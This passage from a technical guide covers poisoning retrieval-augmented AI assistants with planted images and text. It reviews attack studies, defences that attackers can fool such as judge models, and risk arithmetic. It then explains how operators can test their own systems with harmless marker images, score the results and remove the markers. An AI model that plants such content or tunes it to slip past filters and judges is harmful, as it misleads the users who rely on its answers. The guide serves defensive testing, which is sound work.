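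In a limited comparison by Liang and colleagues, with 30,000 photographs in the corpus, CLIP's retrieval success was about 4 percentage points higher in Flickr30k than in COCO. With captions, the difference was 6 to 10 points. A store of engineering drawings or receipts could differ from these two collections of everyday photographs much more than they differ from each other.

### Defences the attacker may or may not expect

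Most attack studies report their main results on undefended systems, so their success rates are too high for systems with defences that the attacker hasn't prepared for. Tests of defences often understate success rates, because they try the defence only against attackers who don't know about it.

Thornton's work on hybrid retrieval, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, illustrates both problems. The score for a document is

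score = α × (embedding similarity) + (1 − α) × (keyword match)

with both parts scaled to run from 0 to 1. On the security forum's 67,941 documents, searching by embeddings alone (α = 1) retrieved both planted texts in 19 of 50 attacks, or 38%. At each of the three lower values of α that Thornton tried, hybrid retrieval reduced this to zero.

Thornton then prepared texts for both parts of the score, and the system retrieved them in all 25 attempts. Success, which also required the attack to go unnoticed, was 20% when α was 0.7 and 44% when it was 0.3. Retrieval therefore rose from the original 38% to 100%, and success rose from 6% to between 20% and 44%. The second test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, which may explain part of the rise. Thornton concludes that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks much harder, but bases this on comparing the new success rates with the original 38%,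 which counts only retrieval. These figures don't show that hybrid retrieval stops an attacker who prepares texts for both parts of the score.

It may do even less against an edited photograph, because the keyword part can search only the caption or other attached text, and a harmless caption already contains the question's main words.

Shereen and colleagues tested another common defence, in which a second model judges whether the retrieved image is relevant, whether the answer agrees with the image and whether the answer addresses the question. On average, two of the three judges passed no more than 3% of the attacked answers on any of these checks. When the researchers prepared the page to fool a particular judge, it passed that judge's checks 79% to 100% of the time but didn't fool the other judges.

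The researchers conclude that judging doesn't make these systems more robust. That is fair if the attacker knows which judge the company uses, but two of the judges caught nearly everything from an outsider who didn't. Edited photographs, however, would probably pass all three checks. In the pump example, the photograph is relevant, the false answer agrees with it, and that answer addresses the question.

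A system can also generate a separate answer from each retrieved item and take a majority vote. Shereen and colleagues say this could easily detect their attack, because they planted only one image, but they didn't test the defence. They warn that it often slows the system and may make ordinary answers worse. It also needs several genuine images that can each answer the question, which a company may not have.

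Results for text defences are of little use in predicting how well planted images would work. Chang and colleagues found that a filter for unnatural wording failed once the attacker repeated the planted text, but such a filter has nothing to check in a photograph. A second round of ranking reduced the success rate of Hu and colleagues' attack only from 88% to 78%. Nobody has run the equivalent test with an edited photograph, so its success rate might be higher or lower.

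The answering model's training can also be a defence. Thornton gave five models the planted texts directly, in 15 scenarios designed to elicit harmful instructions. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 14 with Llama 4 and 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, a separate judging model found a safety violation in only one of Claude's answers, so the success measure evidently counted some answers that repeated planted material without doing much harm. This defence also depends on the model recognising something dangerous, and a photograph of a valve in the wrong position contains no forbidden request for it to recognise.

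### Multiplying the four conditions

For an edited photograph, Liang and colleagues supply figures for the last two of the four conditions for harm. These are CLIP's 66.75% retrieval success among 30,000 COCO photographs and a 69.8% chance that a model with the photograph gives the attacker's answer, averaged over the six answering models and over easy and hard questions. Multiplying the two gives

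0.6675 × 0.698 = 0.466, or about 47%

which is the chance of harm if the photograph is certain to enter the corpus and survive processing.

Now suppose that it has a 50% chance of entering and, if it enters, a 90% chance of surviving in a usable form. Both numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, and no study measured them. The chance of harm becomes

0.50 × 0.90 × 0.6675 × 0.698 = 0.210, or about 21%

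The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions, which it marks with an asterisk.

| Case | Enters | Survives | Retrieved | Changes output | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 100%* | 100%* | 66.75% | 69.8% | 47% |
| Uncertain entry | 50%* | 90%* | 66.75% | 69.8% | 21% |
| The same, with a genuine picture of the subject in the corpus | 50%* | 90%* | 30%* | 69.8% | 9% |
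| Entry almost always blocked | 1%* | 90%* | 66.75% | 69.8% | 0.4% |

The 30% in the third row comes from the rough estimate that an edited photograph would outrank its original a little under half the time. The 69.8% in that row may be too high if the system retrieves both pictures, because the model would then receive two contradictory versions.

The chance of harm is fifty times lower in the fourth row than in the second, although the models are the same. Published attack studies give no figure for the first column, so for many systems the number that most affects the result is also the least certain.

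The 21% estimate also applies only if the attacker has a convincing edit to plant. Liang and colleagues produced one 73% of the time, which lowers the estimate for a single question and a single attempt to about 15%.

A chance of 21% per question can still add up. Suppose an attacker plants one photograph for each of five questions, and somebody asks all five. If the five attempts were independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer would be

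1 − (1 − 0.210)⁵ = 69%

They probably wouldn't be independent, because the same upload form or mail filter would treat all five alike. If either all five photographs enter or none does, the calculation changes to

0.50 × [1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.466)⁵] = 47%

The first formula overestimates the risk here because it counts the attacker's five attempts as separate chances to get in, when a company can stop all five by closing the channel. Slightly improving the retriever only lowers each attempt's odds of success.

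None of the studies discussed here measured an image attack from start to finish in a live system. Liang and colleagues and Shereen and colleagues added the images to their own test corpora. Chang and colleagues say they probed no real deployments, and Thornton tested a copy of the vendor's documents rather than the vendor's own assistant. EchoLeak did get from an outside email to a changed response in a commercial product, but it used text. The vandalised Wikipedia picture reached Siri's users without a model having to interpret it. The 21% figure therefore combines measurements from one laboratory system with assumptions about another, and an assessor should replace each factor with a local measurement where possible.

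## Testing one's own system route by route

The 21% estimate uses assumed figures for entry and survival, but operators can measure these on their own systems. With the system owner's permission, testers submit harmless images through each route and track each one from submission to answer. Each image contains an invented fact that appears nowhere else, so an answer that repeats the fact almost certainly drew on the image.

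### Making and submitting the markers

Suppose the factory's technicians often ask where to find spare parts. A marker could be a photograph of a storage cabinet labelled "feed pump gaskets", with the number 7316 on the label and a heron painted on the door. If the index holds the number but no trace of the heron, the system is probably extracting text and discarding the rest of the image. At worst, this marker makes a technician waste a few minutes looking for the cabinet, whereas a marker about the position of a valve could injure somebody.

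Each marker needs its own number, animal and subject. The tester can then tell from the answer which image reached the model, and the markers don't compete with one another.

The testers should list every route and use each as an outsider would. They might email a marker from an ordinary outside address, share one from a personal drive account, upload one as a supplier's guest, post one through the customer photo form, add one to a product listing from a new seller account, and put one on a page that the crawler visits. Somebody in charge has to know about the test, but the people who review uploads shouldn't, because they would look harder than usual.

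Markers on public pages can spread. Researchers at Gothenburg University invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and published fake papers about it. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot presented the disease as real. Operators should therefore put markers on the public web only when testing an assistant with live search, and should use only trivial markers on their own sites.

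Such a test can give results quickly. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain describes posting an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists on a little-visited personal website. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated it, and eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) quotes Germain as saying this took less than 24 hours. Germain posted text, and an image may take longer.

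For each marker, the testers record what happened at each of the four conditions:

| Condition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Enters | Whether it reached the index, and how long after submission |
| Survives | The stored caption, the extracted text, and the size and quality of any stored picture |
| Retrieved | Its rank for each question, even below the cut-off, and which users' accounts could retrieve it |
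| Changes output | Whether the answer repeats the fact, mentions it but doubts it, or leaves it out, and whether it cites the image |

Testers have to use the live system to check whether the markers enter and survive, because only that system has the real mail filter and upload checks. It is better to ask the test questions on a private copy of the index, made after the markers have entered, so that no employee sees the answers. A company that uses a hosted assistant such as Copilot usually can't make a copy, so it has to ask the questions from test accounts on the live service.

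### Questions from the logs

A tester who has just made a picture of cabinet 7316 will tend to ask about "the feed pump gasket cabinet", which nearly repeats the label. In *ViDoRe Benchmark V2*, Macé, Loison and Faysse (2025) criticise earlier retrieval tests for using questions like this, because real users rarely phrase a question in a document's own words. When they used models to write questions, they gave the models only summaries and other limited information about the documents.

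Planted texts are retrieved much more often when they share words with the question. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five texts for each of 162 long scientific questions and varied how many of the question's words the texts contained. When the texts contained two of the main words, about 20% of them, at least one text reached the top ten for 39.5% of questions. With four words, this rose to 89.5%. When the texts contained the whole question, at least one reached the top ten for all 300 questions in the full set. A tester who borrows a few words from the marker could therefore more than double the measured retrieval rate.

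To avoid this, one person can pick real questions from the logs and tell a colleague only the subject, such as "where we keep pump spares". The colleague then makes the marker without seeing the wording, much like an attacker who can guess what people ask about but not how they phrase it. If the logs contain no questions on a subject, a planted image about it would affect few people, however well it ranked.

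If a new system doesn't have enough logs, a model can write the questions, but somebody has to check them. In *VL-DocIR*, Ott, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 388,389 questions about page images and kept 271,760 after filtering out those that were unclear, had doubtful answers or used phrases such as "in the table".

The testers should also ask every question before planting anything. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the term "knowledge-gap canaries" for questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the knowledge base. The assistant should decline to answer them, and the paper counts any attempt as a violation, even a correct one. If the factory's assistant already invents cabinet numbers, the testers need to know that before they attribute one to a marker.

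### The whole corpus, with its settings

A sample of a few thousand files is easier to test than the full corpus, but it contains fewer files that could outrank the marker. In *DR Pixel* (2026), which searches documents as page images, enlarging the corpus from 20,000 to 99,055 documents lowered the rate of finding the right page by 8 percentage points with the best model and by 12.5 with GPT-5.4. The drop can be much larger when many items are similar. *FormBench* (2026) tested text retrievers on patents for chemical formulations, and their scores fell by 31% to 82% as the corpus grew from about 23,000 passages to about 749,000.

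The copy also needs the production system's search settings. Large indexes usually use approximate search, which saves time by not comparing the question with every item, but misses some close matches. *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026) describes an index that grew from about 20,000 passages to about 73,000. The share of questions with a right passage in the top five fell from 100% to 95% at the default setting, and recovered to 99% when the developers widened the search. A marker could therefore fail on the live system but succeed on a copy with different settings, or the reverse.

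### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

Scoring the test by counting the answers that contain "7316" can hide a lot, as Dahal and Xiong (2026) show for similar counts in *Prevented is Not Protected*. They planted false text passages for 100 questions from each of two standard collections, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They saved four answers to each question, one for each combination of planted passages or none and a defence or none.

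With one planted passage per question in HotpotQA, 60 of the 100 undefended answers contained the attacker's answer. The total was still 60 with a defence adapted from a system called TrustRAG, because the�attacker's answer disappeared from 20 responses but appeared in 20 that had not contained it before.

Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 answers that had changed. They found that 16 of the 20 apparent preventions were real, but only 6 of the 20 apparent new failures were. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. When a separate model judged whether each answer endorsed the falsehood, 35 did without the defence and 11 did with it. The defence can therefore look useless or quite effective, depending on how one scores the same saved answers.

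The figure of 11 needs careful interpretation because the judging model was uncertain about another 10 answers. On ordinary questions without planted passages, it couldn't decide whether the answer was correct in 147 of 200 cases with the defence, compared with 80 of 200 without it, so the defence may have lowered the attack's success partly by making answers vaguer. A simpler defence, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, raised endorsement of the false answer from 35 to 61.

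The number of planted items can matter more than anything else. With one planted passage, a detector that looked for an unusual gap between the retrieved passages' scores caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks. An operator who tested only that case would report a success rate of 1%. With five planted passages, the undefended attack succeeded 96 times and the detector caught none of them, because the planted passages filled all five places and left no genuine passages to compare them with.

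Dahal and Xiong also ran control tests to find out which answers the planted text had caused. Before any text was planted, 17 of the 100 HotpotQA answers already contained the attacker's answer. Afterwards 60 did, and 46 of those were new. When the researchers removed the planted passages from the model's input without replacing them, the attacker's answer disappeared from 45 of the 46. When they kept one planted passage at a time, a single passage was enough to produce the attacker's answer in 57 of the 60 cases.

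All of this concerns text, and the defences were adapted from published ones, but the same controls suit marker images. Testers should read the answers instead of only searching them for the number, repeat the questions with the marker removed, and try one group of questions with enough markers to fill the top-k. They should also compare results with each defence on and off.

### How much a run of failures proves

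Suppose that 60 markers go through a route and no answer repeats an invented fact. The true success rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 60 failures in a row 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have yet to see a complication approximate the upper limit on its rate by dividing 3 by the number of cases. For 60 trials without a success, that gives 3/60, or 5%. A statistics page from the University of York uses a stricter two-sided version, with 0.025 in place of 0.05, which gives 6.0%. To lower the one-sided limit to 1%, the operator would need 299 trials without a success.

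The formula requires independent trials. Sixty questions about one emailed photograph test the mail filter only once. If the 60 trials were six photographs with ten questions each, it is safer to count them as six trials. If none of the six succeeds, the upper limit on the share of photographs that would succeed on at least one of their ten questions is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. Dahal and Xiong's questions similarly shared planted passages in groups of ten, so they calculated their margins of error by group. Varying the sender, the day and the file type makes trials through one route more independent.

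Finding zero successes also means little unless the test could have detected one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators report a positive control, a case in which the effect should appear. Here, an administrator can put a marker directly into the index and ask the assistant about it using the label's exact wording. If the assistant still doesn't repeat the number, the test may be faulty.

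Incomplete runs can also make a system look safer than it is. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of planted instructions, the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 3.2%, but a spending cap had cut the runs short. Testers should report timeouts and unreadable answers separately, then recalculate the rate with all of them counted as successful attacks to see how much it could change.

### Two routes with the same success rate

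In this invented example, the factory sends 100 markers by outside email and uploads 100 to a supplier's folder, each with one question.

| Stage | Outside email | Supplier's folder |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Entered the index | 12 | 100 |
| Survived in usable form | 10 (83% of those that entered) | 96 (96%) |
| Retrieved | 9 (90% of those that survived) | 12 (12.5%) |
| Answer repeated the fact | 8 (89% of those retrieved) | 8 (67%) |

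Both routes have an end-to-end rate of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. But the mail controls stop 88 of the 100 emailed markers, and 8 of the 12 that get past them succeed. The operator should find out how the 12 got in. If all of them went to a group address that the mail rule doesn't cover, extending the rule to that address would stop emails like these.

Nothing stops the supplier's uploads from entering the index. They mostly fail because other items rank higher, and a small change to the system could remove that protection. If a developer raised *k* enough to double the number of folder markers retrieved, the folder's rate would rise to about 16%. The email rate could reach only about 9%, because the index holds just 10 emailed markers in usable form. The folder needs an employee to check files before they enter the index.

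Testers who record only whether the final answer was wrong can miss a filter's effect. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) planted 104 pages containing instructions, and all of them reached the top five results. Neither of the two small models tested carried out an instruction in any confirmed case, so measured success was zero with or without a filter. But the filter kept the instruction from the model in 83 of the 104 cases, which might matter a great deal with a model more likely to follow such instructions.

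Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, advise giving each trial one identifier throughout and reporting each stage's pass rate both as a share of all the original trials and as a share of those that passed the previous stage. They cite a text attack that passed retrieval in 91% of 200 trials, a second round of ranking in 62.5%, and answer generation in 48%. The last stage's rate rises to 77% when only the trials that reached it are counted, so that figure isn't comparable with another system's end-to-end rate, which counts all trials.

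Few emailed markers get past the filter in this example, so the email percentages for later stages are based on 12 markers or fewer. The operator can measure those stages better by placing extra markers in the index by hand, as long as it doesn't count them in the entry rate.

### What a skilled attacker could add

A marker is an ordinary picture that nobody has tuned to rank highly or persuade the model. Chang and colleagues found that optimisation could raise the retrieval rate of planted text from zero to almost 100%, so a low rate for markers is weak evidence that a capable attacker would fail. If such an attacker's images always ranked high enough to be retrieved, and the model repeated their content as often as it repeated the markers' content, the folder's rate would rise from 8% to 64% (96% × 8/12). The email rate would still be about 9%.

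Tests of whether a marker image can enter the system are a better guide to real attacks when the control ignores image content. A rule that excludes all outside mail treats a marker and an optimised image the same way. A moderation model that inspects the pixels may treat them differently, since a skilled attacker can prepare an image to get past it.

The test can also overstate the danger. Nothing in the corpus or the model's own knowledge contradicts an invented cabinet number, but both would contradict a false picture of a well-documented pump. The markers also contain no instructions, so they don't test whether planted instructions would work.

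### Removing the markers

At the end, the testers delete every marker at its source, wait for the next synchronisation and check each place where the system might have kept something:

- **Captions and extracted text:** search the index for "7316" and for the heron.
- **Embeddings:** search with the marker image itself and look well below the usual cut-off. A close match with no source file is a leftover.
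- **Stored pictures:** look in the media store, thumbnails and caches, and in any mailbox or folder to which somebody forwarded or saved a copy.
- **Answers:** ask the original questions again in new conversations and from several accounts. The assistant should respond as it did before the test.

If the retriever no longer returns the marker but the assistant still gives the number, the number may remain in a saved answer or in the assistant's memory of earlier conversations. The tester also has to delete the private copy of the index and its backups.

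Public markers are harder to withdraw. The preprint server took down both papers on bixonimania, an invented disease, but the disease now has its own Wikipedia page, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*.

The testers should time an image's removal as carefully as its entry. If a caption remains for nine days after its photograph is deleted, a real poisoned image could keep affecting answers for about that long after someone finds and deletes it.
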